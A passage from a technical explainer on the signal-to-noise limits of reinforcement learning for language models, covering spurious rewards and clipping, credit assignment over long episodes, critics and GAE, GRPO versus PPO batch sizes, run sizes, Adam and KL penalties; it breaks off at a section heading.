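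With random rewards, every behavior has a Δ of zero, so the average policy gradient is also zero and training should only make the policy drift randomly. Chance can make one of several equal behaviors dominant, as it did among equally rewarded actions, but it should not consistently favor the behaviors that solve math problems.

Shao and colleagues found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics, became substantially more accurate after training on random or incorrect rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits them with being the first to demonstrate this. Random rewards are more revealing because incorrect rewards can still favor a useful habit, such as ending with a clearly stated answer. A response has to state an answer to match even a wrong one.

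### How clipping can favor common behaviors

One explanation is clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far an action's probability can move on one batch. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when the policy is still the one that generated the responses, but on later updates it can stop the effects of random rewards from canceling out.

Suppose a model has two ways of continuing a solution and chooses the common one 90 percent of the time. Rewards are assigned by coin flip, and clipping begins when an option's probability rises or falls by more than 20 percent of its old value. By chance, the first updates lower the common option to 85 percent and raise the rare one from 10 to 15 percent, which is 1.5 times its old probability. When the next update includes a sample of the rare option, clipping blocks a positive advantage, because it would raise the probability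 further, but a negative advantage still has its full effect. The positive and negative advantages no longer cancel, so the policy moves back toward the common option.

If the first updates instead raise the common option to 95 percent, the rare option's probability halves. Clipping then blocks updates from the rare option's negative advantages, and the policy again moves back.

Together, the two corrections make the log-odds drift, on average, toward the option that was already more common. They begin when that option has fallen to 88 percent or risen to 92 percent. The fall is 0.20 in log-odds and the rise is 0.25, so random steps reach the lower limit more often. The correction is also about 43 percent stronger there than at the upper limit, because the factor p(1 − p) is larger. If both options start at 50 percent, the two sides are symmetric and there is no drift.

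This calculation covers a single choice between two options, and the size of the drift depends on the settings and on how often updates reach the limits. The experiments by Wang, Xu and Kim and their colleagues all used a higher upper limit of 28 percent, which lets rare options gain more probability and weakens the drift. If the trainer uses each batch for only one update, as in the Tencent experiment, clipping never takes effect and so introduces no bias.

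*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads its choices) without extracting information from the rewards. It also cautions that a low-entropy policy can still be poor.

Making a model's common choices more common can raise its accuracy without teaching it anything new. Before Xu and Ding trained it, Qwen3-8B solved 48.1 percent of the competition problems on an average attempt. Taking the most common of its 32 answers to each problem raised this to 57.1 percent. A version that always gave its most common answer would score nine points higher. The same change would hurt a model whose most common answers were usually wrong, so random rewards could help one family of models and not another.

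### The dispute over contamination

Critics have suggested that the gains instead come from memorized answers, because Qwen2.5-Math may have seen some of the test problems and their answers during its earlier training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to this kind of data contamination. On this account, training on meaningless rewards helps the model recall those answers.

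*Spurious Rewards Paradox* claims that particular layers of the network are responsible for a switch from reasoning to recall. To choose its test questions, it assumed that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterward had leaked into the earlier training data. This criterion is weak because a model that began using its best method more consistently would also correctly answer questions it had previously missed, and the criterion would count them as leaked.

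*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that contamination did not affect its experiments, because none of its training datasets are among the sources that Qwen2.5-Math's developer lists. This is reasonable evidence, but the list may be incomplete, and the test problems could be contaminated even if the training problems are not.

The two explanations are compatible. Clipping could make a model's common choices more common, and contamination could be the reason those choices led to right answers. Either way, accuracy rose even though the random reward gave right answers no advantage.

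A behavior can therefore spread during training without earning more reward. To check for this, a trainer could repeat the run with the rewards shuffled among the responses in each group, keeping everything else the same. If the behavior spreads just as fast across several such runs, its growth comes from the training method. Shuffling would not reveal the length bias, which arises only when wrong answers consistently score below average. To test for that, the trainer would have to repeat the run with the original rewards but without dividing by length.

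## A small early benefit in a long episode: credit assignment

In the examples so far, it didn't matter when in an episode a behavior occurred, but in a long task it does. An agent that reads a project's documentation before programming may benefit only hours later, after hundreds of unrelated successes and failures that also affect its reward. Credit assignment means working out which actions in an episode caused its reward, and it is especially hard when a benefit is small and comes late.

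### The key and the apples

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with tasks in three phases. In one task, Key-to-Door, a simulated agent first has five seconds to explore two connected rooms, where it can pick up a key. It then spends 30 seconds in another room collecting apples worth 5 points each. Finally it reaches a locked door, which it can open for 10 points if it has the key. The key has no effect on the apples.

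Each of 120 squares contains an apple with probability 0.3, so an agent that collects every apple earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25. If two such agents play one episode each and only one of them uses the key, the other still gets the higher total more than a third of the time.

To see what this does to learning, let g be the gradient ∇log π for the early actions, M the total reward from the middle phase and L the late payoff, with M and L measured from their averages. The update for the early actions is

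g(M + L) = gM + gL.

The early actions do not affect M, and g averages to zero, so gM also averages to zero. The apples leave the average update unchanged. But they do add to its variance, because the average squared length of gM is

Var(M) × E|g|².

Hung and colleagues define the SNR as a squared ratio, the squared length of the average update divided by its variance. Their approximate result is

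squared SNR ≈ |E[gL]|² / (Var(M) × E|g|² + V₀),

where V₀ is the variance the update would have without a middle phase. When the middle rewards vary a lot, the squared SNR is inversely proportional to their variance.

Suppose an early choice is worth 1 point, the policy makes it in half of episodes, and the unrelated rewards that follow have a standard deviation of 10. In the two-action formulas, E|g|² is p(1 − p) = 0.25 and the average update is also 0.25, so one episode has a squared SNR of about 0.25²/(100 × 0.25) = 0.0025. An SNR of 2 requires a squared SNR of 4, which takes 1,600 episodes, as the earlier sample-count formula also gives for Δ = 1 and σ = 10. If the policy makes the choice in only 1 percent of episodes, reaching the same SNR takes about 40,000 episodes.

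Without the middle rewards, and with the average reward as the baseline, every episode would move the policy in the right direction. If the middle phase lasts twice as long and its rewards are independent, the variance of their sum doubles, and so does the number of episodes needed. Larger batches help, but Hung and colleagues point out that a sufficiently variable middle phase can obscure the early benefit in a batch of any given size.

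### Skipping the middle phase

Their own remedy, Temporal Value Transport, connects the payoff directly to the early choice. The agent stores what it sees in memory and learns to predict its future rewards. At the door, it can predict them better by recalling whether it picked up the key. When the agent recalls an earlier moment strongly enough, the algorithm adds the reward the agent now predicts to the reward recorded for that moment.

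The agent with value transport learned to fetch the key, while none of the comparison agents did so reliably. One comparison agent, which had no separate memory, did learn the task when the researchers made the apple rewards less variable, so its main obstacle was noise rather than a lack of memory. In another task, the agent had to look for a colored square in the first phase and recognize it in the last. With value transport, it learned this faster than the comparison agents, even when the apples were worth nothing.

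The journal version, *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (2019), also describes the method's limits. In tasks without long delays, the transported rewards can bias the policy, and the agent did slightly worse on one such task. The method also did not help in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player must stumble on a long sequence of actions before earning any reward. Value transport can only strengthen a connection the agent has already come across by chance.

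### Discounting

An older remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives n steps after an action by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37 percent of its value. Distant rewards then add less noise, but the average update no longer points toward the highest total reward.

In Key-to-Door, the agent acts 15 times a second, so the 30-second apple phase lasts 450 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, a reward 450 steps away counts for about a hundred-millionth of its value. With γ = 0.998, it counts for 41 percent.

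Even mild discounting makes this kind of problem harder, because it shrinks the late payoff more than the unrelated rewards that come before it. If the noise in the 1,600-episode example is spread evenly over 450 steps, discounting with γ = 0.998 raises the number of episodes needed to about 4,500. Discounting helps when the payoff comes soon and most of the noise comes afterward. If the payoff came after ten steps, γ = 0.96 would reduce the number needed from 1,600 to about 100.

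Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) note in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that γ is commonly 1 in language-model training. Every token then gets full credit for the final reward, however much later it arrives.

### Critics and generalized advantage estimation

A critic used only as a baseline removes differences in reward that existed before an action, which helps with actions late in an episode. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in long dialogues, using a group average as the baseline leaves extra variance when some conversations are already going better than others at the same turn. A critic conditioned on the conversation so far removes this variance. It helps little with an early choice, because most of the noise in the reward comes from what happens afterward.

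To remove later noise, the trainer has to replace some of the actual rewards with the critic's predictions, a technique known as bootstrapping. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses, lets the trainer choose how much to bootstrap. Let V(t) be the critic's prediction at step t and r(t) the reward for that step. Without discounting, the critic's surprise at step t is

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t + 1) − V(t),

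and the advantage estimate is

δ(t) + λδ(t + 1) + λ²δ(t + 2) + …,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual later rewards minus V(t). This estimate has no bias from bootstrapping but contains all the later noise. With λ = 0, only the first surprise counts.

In the 1-point choice example, a perfect critic raises its prediction by half a point as soon as the agent makes the choice. With λ = 0, the advantage estimate is +0.5, with no noise from the middle phase.

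But the critic must learn this from the same noisy rewards. If it estimates the rewards separately for episodes with and without the choice, it also needs about 1,600 episodes to detect the difference with an SNR of 2. It can do this faster if it learns that the choice doesn't affect the middle rewards, because it can then use all the episodes to predict them.

### What happens when the critic misses the benefit

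Wei and colleagues set λ according to the length of the episode:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH),

where H is the number of steps. At the first step, the final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the advantage estimate, however long the episode. A smaller α means heavier bootstrapping.

In the rereading example, suppose a model rereads the question at the start of half its responses, which raises its success rate by one percentage point. Suppose also that the luck that determines whether the answer is right is spread evenly over the rest of the response, and that the critic's value estimates track it perfectly as it happens. The table gives the number of episodes needed for an SNR of 2, depending on whether those estimates also reflect the benefit of rereading.

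| Setting | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Episodes if the critic recognizes the benefit | Episodes if the critic misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 2,000 | about 1 trillion |
| α = 0.5 | 0.14 | 9,800 | 540,000 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.51 | 22,000 | 84,000 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Bootstrapping can make learning 20 times as fast or practically impossible, depending on whether the critic's value estimates reflect the early benefit. If they don't, the benefit appears only in the prediction error at the final reward, and bootstrapping reduces the weight of that error more than the weight of noise from earlier in the episode. With λ = 0, the policy would then never learn to reread.

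A critic can also be slightly wrong in the other direction. Let D be the advantage that the critic attributes to rereading, Δ its true advantage and w the weight of the final reward. If D stays the same until the end of the episode, the average advantage estimates with and without rereading differ by

(1 − w)D + wΔ.

With α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.01, this is zero when D is about −0.0016. If the critic favors responses without rereading by more than that, the average update makes rereading less common, and a larger batch makes this outcome more certain.

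Such an error could easily go unnoticed. Critics usually learn by minimizing squared prediction error, and rereading explains only 0.01 percent of the variance in reward, so a critic that doesn't account for rereading is almost as accurate as one that does. In Wei and colleagues' math experiments, a critic given only the same information as the policy explained about half the variance in reward at the last token.

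Bootstrapping may still be worthwhile overall. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, chose λ ≈ 0.999888, which keeps about 40 percent of the final signal at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On Reasoning Gym, a set of reasoning tasks, this setting gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, averaged over two runs. Small changes in λ have large effects in long responses. With λ = 0.95, less than 1 percent of the final signal would remain after 100 tokens.

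### Sampling several continuations

A trainer can also estimate the value of an intermediate point without a critic by saving the state there, letting the policy continue from it several times, and averaging the rewards. The average is unbiased and becomes less noisy with more continuations.

The savings depend on where the continuations start. If they start right after the early choice, they still include the whole middle phase, so detecting the 1-point benefit takes about 800 continuations with the choice and 800 without it, the same total of 1,600 as before. This saves many episodes only if the policy rarely makes the choice, because the trainer can then force it in half of the continuations instead of running 40,000 ordinary episodes.

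Starting the continuations just before the delayed reward takes much less compute. In Key-to-Door, the apple phase is over by the time the agent reaches the door, so a few continuations with the key and a few without it are enough to measure the key's value there. But this comparison misses any effect the key had earlier, so the trainer has to assume there was none.

The method also needs more computing power. Eight continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in a response add about as many tokens as 40 full responses. A trainer can restart a math solution at any token, but restoring the state of a computer that an agent has been using is harder, and restoring a live website is often impossible.

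### How episode length affects the noise

Language-model training often gives only a final reward between 0 and 1, so the reward itself cannot vary more in longer episodes. The gradient still becomes noisier because an episode contains more actions. Wei and colleagues write the gradient from one episode as r(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_H), where r is the final reward and each X is ∇log π for one action. Given everything that came before it, each X averages to zero. The products of gradients from different steps therefore also average to zero, and only the squared lengths add up. If the average squared length is at most C at every step, then

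variance of the gradient ≤ CH.

The gradient noise scale is therefore at most CH/|g|² − 1, where g is now the average gradient. The noise scale grows at most linearly with episode length as long as the average gradient does not shrink. If the agent instead receives a reward at every step, the total reward can also grow with H, and the variance bound grows as H³.

Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale on their two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah it controls a two-legged runner.

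| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

The noise scale rose with length in both tasks, but very unevenly. In Pendulum, nearly all of the increase came between 5 and 25 actions. The measurements come from policies trained separately for each length, so the average gradient also differed.

A longer episode can also reduce the advantage of a single early habit. Suppose rereading raises the success rate of a task's first stage from 50 to 51 percent, and ten more stages must also succeed, each with a probability of 90 percent. The advantage then shrinks from 0.01 to about 0.0035. Rewards vary less because most episodes fail, but the number of episodes needed for an SNR of 2 still rises from 40,000 to about 190,000.

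### When GRPO catches up with PPO

GRPO has no critic, so it avoids bootstrapping bias but has a lot of noise. Wei and colleagues did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to find out when PPO's critic is worth having. PPO and GRPO used the same policy-update objective and differed in how they estimated advantages.

| Task | Maximum episode length | Episodes per update | Updates | Runs per setting |
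|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and HalfCheetah | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4 to 65,536 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Math problems | 4,096 tokens | 4 to 4,096 | 800 | 3 |
| Terminal tasks | 65,536 tokens | 128 to 2,048 | 200 | 1 |

They trained Qwen2.5-3B Base on 10,000 math problems. For the terminal tasks, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to use a computer by typing commands for up to 64 turns. The critics had information that the policies did not, such as the correct answer to a math problem or the tests used to grade a terminal task.

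The researchers explain their results with an extended version of the cosine formula from the discussion of batch size:

expected cosine similarity ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B).

Here ν is the noise scale, and c is the cosine similarity between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but cannot raise the similarity above c.

Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO's critic lowers these to c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With 64 episodes per update, the expected similarity is 0.20 for PPO and 0.13 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 4,300 episodes per update. At 65,536, GRPO reaches 0.97 and PPO reaches 0.79.

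The measurements in HalfCheetah followed this pattern. PPO's average gradient was always less accurate than GRPO's, but its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, PPO's gradient became less accurate as training went on.

The next table shows the batch size at which GRPO caught up with PPO in actual training. "Ahead" means GRPO led at that batch size and every larger one tested. "Level" means PPO did not lead at that batch size or any larger one tested, and the two tied at the largest.

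| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | ahead from 256 | ahead from 1,024 | ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | ahead at 65,536 | level at 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | ahead from 4,096 | level at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
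| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Math | ahead from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | not tested | level at 2,048 | level at 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches for longer episodes and for the more complex robot. In the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1) gave almost the same scores as light bootstrapping with α = 1.5.

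In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another with batches of 2,048. PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. But Wei and colleagues trained each terminal agent only once. They tested the finished agents eight times, which measures how much the test scores vary but not how much results would vary between training runs. The comparison with math also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

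### Bias that remains in large batches

In the math experiments, increasing the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 episodes raised the average test score of the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO only from 46.3 to 46.9 percent. It remained below GRPO, which scored 48.3 and 48.1 percent at the same batch sizes. A biased critic would produce this result, but Wei and colleagues measured the bias directly only in the control tasks.

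Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated the exact effect of such a bias in a simple control problem. The agent tries to keep a quantity near zero despite a hidden influence that pushes the quantity around. The policy has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it corrects deviations. At the best value, about 1.65, the policy performs only 10.4 percent worse than an ideal controller.

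The critic's input includes the quantity but not the hidden influence, and the critic greatly overestimates the cost of deviations. The average update is therefore zero only when the adjustable number reaches about 24.8, where the policy's cost is 35 percent higher than at the best value. Six training runs that started at the best value all moved away from it and reached about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. Gözel does not claim that they would eventually reach 24.8. Looking further ahead before relying on the critic removed the problem, but giving the agent a memory did not help.

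A similar error about one weak habit would be harder to detect when training a language model. The alignment c is a single number for the whole gradient. Even at c = 0.99, the part of the average gradient perpendicular to the true gradient is 14 percent as long as the average gradient itself. A weak habit contributes much less than that, so the critic could reverse the habit's part of the gradient while barely changing c. The overall score would also look normal.

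The critic usually keeps learning from actual rewards, so it may eventually correct its error. But if the error has already made the habit rare, the critic gets few examples of the habit to learn from, and the correction takes longer.

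## A full training run: when small advantages add up and when they stop

A critic's error or a poor batch can mislead a single update, but a training run makes hundreds or thousands of them. Consider a run of 1,000 updates with 1,024 responses each, about a million responses in all, and pass-or-fail rewards with σ = 0.5. Rearranging the sample-count formula for two actions gives the smallest advantage this run can resolve at an SNR of 2:

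smallest Δ = 2σ/√(Np(1 − p)).

This comes to 0.2 percentage points of success rate for a behavior present in half of the responses, 1 point for one present in 1 percent, and about 3 points for one present in 0.1 percent.

### Why the steady push outgrows the noise

If a behavior appears in half of the responses and has an advantage of 0.002, each update at a learning rate of 1 raises its log-odds by 0.0005 on average. The noise in each update has a standard deviation of 0.0078, about sixteen times the average increase.

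The pushes all point the same way, so after S updates they add up to S × 0.0005. The noise grows more slowly if its terms are independent. Squaring the sum of S noise terms gives the S individual squares plus the products of every pair, and with independent terms those products average to zero. The variance therefore grows in proportion to S, and the standard deviation in proportion to √S.

| Updates | Total push on the log-odds | Standard deviation of the total noise |
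|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0078 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.078 |
| 244 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

By the end of the run, the average movement would raise the behavior from 50 to about 62 percent of responses, and it would become rarer only through unusually bad luck.

### The size of published runs

Recent runs range from about a quarter of a million responses to more than five million. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), the longest runs make 500 updates, each with 64 problems and eight responses per problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studies a model after 460 updates of 1,024 responses each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 10,400 updates of 512 responses each, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

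*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the run with the most responses here. That run used the paper's method, ScaleRL, to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 updates. The paper describes an earlier long run, Nvidia's ProRL, as about 2,000 updates with a batch size of 64. In the table, this batch size is assumed to mean 64 prompts with 16 responses each.

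| Run | Responses in total | Smallest advantage, behavior at 50 percent | Smallest advantage, behavior at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Learning*, longest runs | 256,000 | 0.40 points | 2.0 points |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 471,000 | 0.29 points | 1.5 points |
| The example above | 1.02 million | 0.20 points | 1.0 point |
| ProRL | 2.05 million | 0.14 points | 0.70 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 0.09 points | 0.44 points |
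| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 15.2 million | 0.05 points | 0.26 points |

The last row assumes 2,048 responses per update. Khatri and colleagues mention 2,048 prompts at one point, which would mean sixteen times as many responses, but the run probably used too little computing time for that. At their usual batch of 768 responses, 1,000 updates took about 1,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, the run would have needed about 470,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch, and it used 100,000.

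These are best cases. They treat every prompt as one the model solves half the time, and they hold p fixed.

They also count responses rather than distinct problems. ScaleRL drew its prompts from about 52,000 math problems and went through them repeatedly. If the effect of rereading varies between problems with a standard deviation of ten points, as in the earlier example, its average over 52,000 problems can easily differ from its average over all such problems by 0.09 points, which is more than the 0.05 points in the table. Further passes over the same problems give a more exact estimate of how much rereading helps on those problems, but cannot show whether it helps on others.

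### Getting the direction right without getting far

As in the two-action problem, training can push a behavior in the right direction while hardly changing how often it occurs. If rereading starts at 1 percent of responses and has an advantage of 0.01, the SNR reaches about 2 after 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 1, but rereading rises only to 1.1 percent.

Growth also slows when a behavior becomes nearly universal, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches either 0 or 1. With the same advantage and learning rate, going from 50 to 90 percent takes about 1,300 updates, from 90 to 99 percent another 9,500, and from 99 to 99.9 percent another 90,000. Over a long run, a weak advantage can make a behavior common but is unlikely to make it appear every time.

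Policies become more certain overall during training. Khatri and colleagues saw entropy fall over the run in all their experiments, and it fell at nearly the same rate per update with batches of 768 and 2,048. A behavior that is rare at the start may be sampled less often later, even if it has never been penalized.

### What Adam does to a weak gradient

Real training runs don't apply the plain update. Most use Adam or a close relative, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v. The step is

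learning rate × m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a parameter's gradient has a steady part g and noise with standard deviation s. If s is much larger than g, Adam's √v is close to s, and the average step is about g/s times the learning rate. For the behavior with an advantage of 0.002, g/s is 0.064. Over 1,000 updates, the steady part moves the parameter by 64 learning rates and the noise moves it by about 32. The SNR is still 2 because Adam rescales the signal and noise together.

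Adam does change the speed of learning. It moves a parameter with a tiny but noiseless gradient by the full learning rate at every update. If a parameter affected only one behavior, Adam would also reduce the disadvantage of rare behaviors. For a behavior with probability p, the signal is proportional to p(1 − p) and the noise to its square root. The signal is therefore 25 times smaller at 1 percent than at 50 percent, but the ratio of signal to noise is only five times smaller. In a network, though, the same parameter affects many behaviors. Adam then divides the weak signal by the noise from all of them, so even a signal with no noise of its own no longer produces full-sized updates.

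The constant ε can undo the rescaling. With the common default of 10⁻⁸, a parameter whose gradients are typically around 10⁻¹⁰ takes steps about 1 percent of their normal size. Khatri and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid this shrinkage.

*Frontier Learning*, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and Kim and colleagues all use a learning rate of one millionth, so each step is small. Even a gradient that never changes sign can move a parameter by only about 0.001 in 1,000 updates, and the weak gradient above moves it by 0.00006. Small movements across many parameters can still add up to a noticeable change in behavior, because a token's probability depends on billions of parameters.

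### Plateaus

Long runs often stop improving before they have learned every behavior that would raise reward. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained for 3,000 updates with 16 responses per prompt. Its math performance had leveled off, and more training of the same kind made it worse. With 512 responses per prompt, it improved again.

Khatri and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted S-shaped curves to success rates on held-out problems to estimate where each run would level off. The estimated ceiling was 60.5 percent with batches of 512, 61.0 percent with 768 and 64.5 percent with 2,048. Based on repeated runs, the error appears to be about two points, so only the largest batch has a clearly higher ceiling.

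Noise could produce such plateaus. In the formula for progress per update from the discussion of batch size, a step gains ε|g|² from moving uphill and loses about ½hε²V/B to noisy overshooting, where ε is now the step size. The two cancel when

|g|² ≈ hεV/(2B).

From then on, the average gradient still points toward improvement, but the noise in each update cancels the gain from its signal. Doubling the batch size halves the squared gradient at which this happens. A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), describes the SNR as setting the "resolution" of what a model can learn. The post presents this idea as speculation and supports it with a familiar observation from pretraining (the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text), where a sudden cut in the learning rate brings a quick improvement and then another plateau.

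Liu and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the tokens that the policy doesn't sample. If an update raises the probability of the sampled tokens, it lowers the probability of the unsampled ones, including any that are correct. A continuation with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 85 percent of groups of 16 samples but from only 0.6 percent of groups of 512. In their simulation, where 10,000 of the 128,000 tokens were correct, small groups left some correct tokens less likely than before, and very large groups eliminated these losses.

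Their theorem covers a single update. Over many updates, a plain policy gradient makes up for these losses when it samples the continuation, so the correct token still gains on average. The losses are better seen as part of the noise, which larger groups reduce. A group of 512 is also more likely to contain a rare solution to a hard problem, and the experiment can't separate this benefit from that of lower noise.

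Noise can make a training run collapse as well as stop its progress. In maze experiments for *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some runs with only four responses per maze and batches of fewer than 256 mazes collapsed. The researchers suspected gradient noise and used batches of 256 instead.

### When the advantage itself changes

So far we have treated Δ as fixed, but the value of a habit changes as the policy changes. The model that generates each batch is the product of all the earlier updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this the most important feature of the training loop.

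During the run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the share of responses without a valid final answer fell from 41 to 3 percent, and the median response length rose from 521 to 3,917 tokens. Training accuracy rose from 7 to 41 percent in the first 50 updates and leveled off at just over 50 percent after about 150. A habit that only helped the model finish with a valid answer would have had a large advantage at first and almost none later.

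An advantage can also change sign. Suppose rereading fixes an error in 1 percent of responses. Once responses have grown long, it also makes 2 percent of them hit the length limit before they reach what would have been a correct answer, so its advantage falls from +0.01 to −0.01. In the noise-free two-action formula, the final probability depends on the sum of the advantages over all updates. If the advantage is positive for the first 400 updates and negative for the next 600, the probability of rereading rises from 50 to 72 percent and then falls to 38. Someone who looked only at the finished model would conclude that rereading had never helped.

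Developers also change the tasks during a run. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and math model that was trained for 300 updates on answer format and then for about 5,000 more. The questions became harder whenever accuracy stayed above 70 percent for about 20 updates. ScaleRL permanently drops any problem that the model solves at least 90 percent of the time. Either rule can change which behaviors increase reward, even if the policy stays the same.

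### Other tasks, same parameters

Training a network on one task also changes parameters that another task uses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, describes thousands of updates that mixed reasoning, tool use, and training on human preferences. DeepSeek combined all three in one stage because training on them one after another can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

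Mixing tasks makes a weak advantage harder to detect. Suppose rereading helps on only 10 percent of the prompts and makes no difference on the rest. If the other prompts don't affect the habit, the smallest advantage detectable from a million responses rises from 0.2 to about 0.6 points. If the model has a single tendency to reread across all prompts, the other prompts add noise but no signal, and the smallest detectable advantage rises to 2 points.

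Updates for other tasks may also push the habit consistently in one direction. For an advantage of 0.002, the reward moves the log-odds by only 0.0005 per update. An equal push in the opposite direction, which changes the habit's frequency by about a hundredth of a percentage point per update, would cancel it. Longer training and larger batches don't help, because its total effect also grows in proportion to the number of updates. Updates for other tasks can also spread a useless habit that shares parameters with a useful one.

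Researchers have measured strong interference of this kind in a different type of reinforcement learning, where a network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that in agents learning Atari video games, a single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10 percent of situations. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

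Much of this change brought no improvement, since it continued at about 5 percent per update after performance had leveled off. It fell sharply when Schaul and colleagues trained only the network's top layer, so sharing parameters across many layers seems to be a main cause. It also fell when they used an algorithm that widens the gaps between the values of different actions, which suggests that near-ties are especially easy to overturn. These figures don't carry over directly to language models. A tiny change can make an agent that always takes the highest-valued action switch to a different one, but it would barely alter the probabilities of a softmax policy such as a language model.

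Overall scores in language-model training show much less interference. In ScaleRL, the estimated ceiling for math was 59.5 percent when the model trained on math and code together and 61.0 percent when it trained on math alone, a difference within the margin of error. The loss of a habit worth a fifth of a point would be hard to detect in a score like this.

### The ceiling set by a KL penalty

Some training recipes keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

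For two actions, the limit this sets is easy to derive. Let p₀ be the behavior's probability under the reference policy. Training then maximizes

Δp − β[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The derivative with respect to p is Δ minus β times the difference between the log-odds of p and of p₀. Setting it to zero gives

rise in log-odds = Δ/β.

The average update does not push the behavior's frequency past this limit, however long training lasts. For an advantage of 0.01, the final frequencies are:

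| β | Rise in log-odds | Behavior starting at 10 percent | Behavior starting at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 12 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 0.01 | 1 | 23 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 0.005 | 2 | 45 percent | 6.9 percent |
| 0.001 | 10 | over 99.9 percent | 99.6 percent |

With β = 0.05, an advantage of one point hardly matters. With β = 0.001, the ceiling is so high that other limits apply first. For example, a behavior that starts at 10 percent would reach only about 30 percent after 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 1.

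A strong penalty also limits how much evidence a run can accumulate. The penalty pulls the log-odds back toward the reference, which wears away the effects of earlier batches, noise and signal alike. At p = 0.5, with β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 1, this takes about 80 updates. Working out the balance between noise and pull gives, for a run of any length,

smallest Δ = 2σ√(ηβ/(2B)),

where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. With batches of 1,024 this is about 0.5 points, more than the 0.2 points that the same run could resolve in 1,000 updates without a penalty.

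The division step in standard GRPO raises the ceiling because it enlarges the advantage but not the penalty. When the rest of the reward has σ = 0.5, the rise in log-odds doubles. In the earlier example, where a grader adds 0.01 for a stylistic habit to otherwise equal scores, the division turns 0.01 into at least 2. The log-odds can then rise by 40 even at β = 0.05, and the penalty no longer restrains the habit. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* omits the division, so the ceiling in the table applies to it.

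A trainer can also raise the ceiling by resetting the reference to the current policy. The recipe behind Liu and colleagues' starting model does this from time to time. Each reset allows the behavior's log-odds to rise by another Δ/β. With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, eleven such rises would take a behavior from 10 to 50 percent.

### Who still uses the penalty

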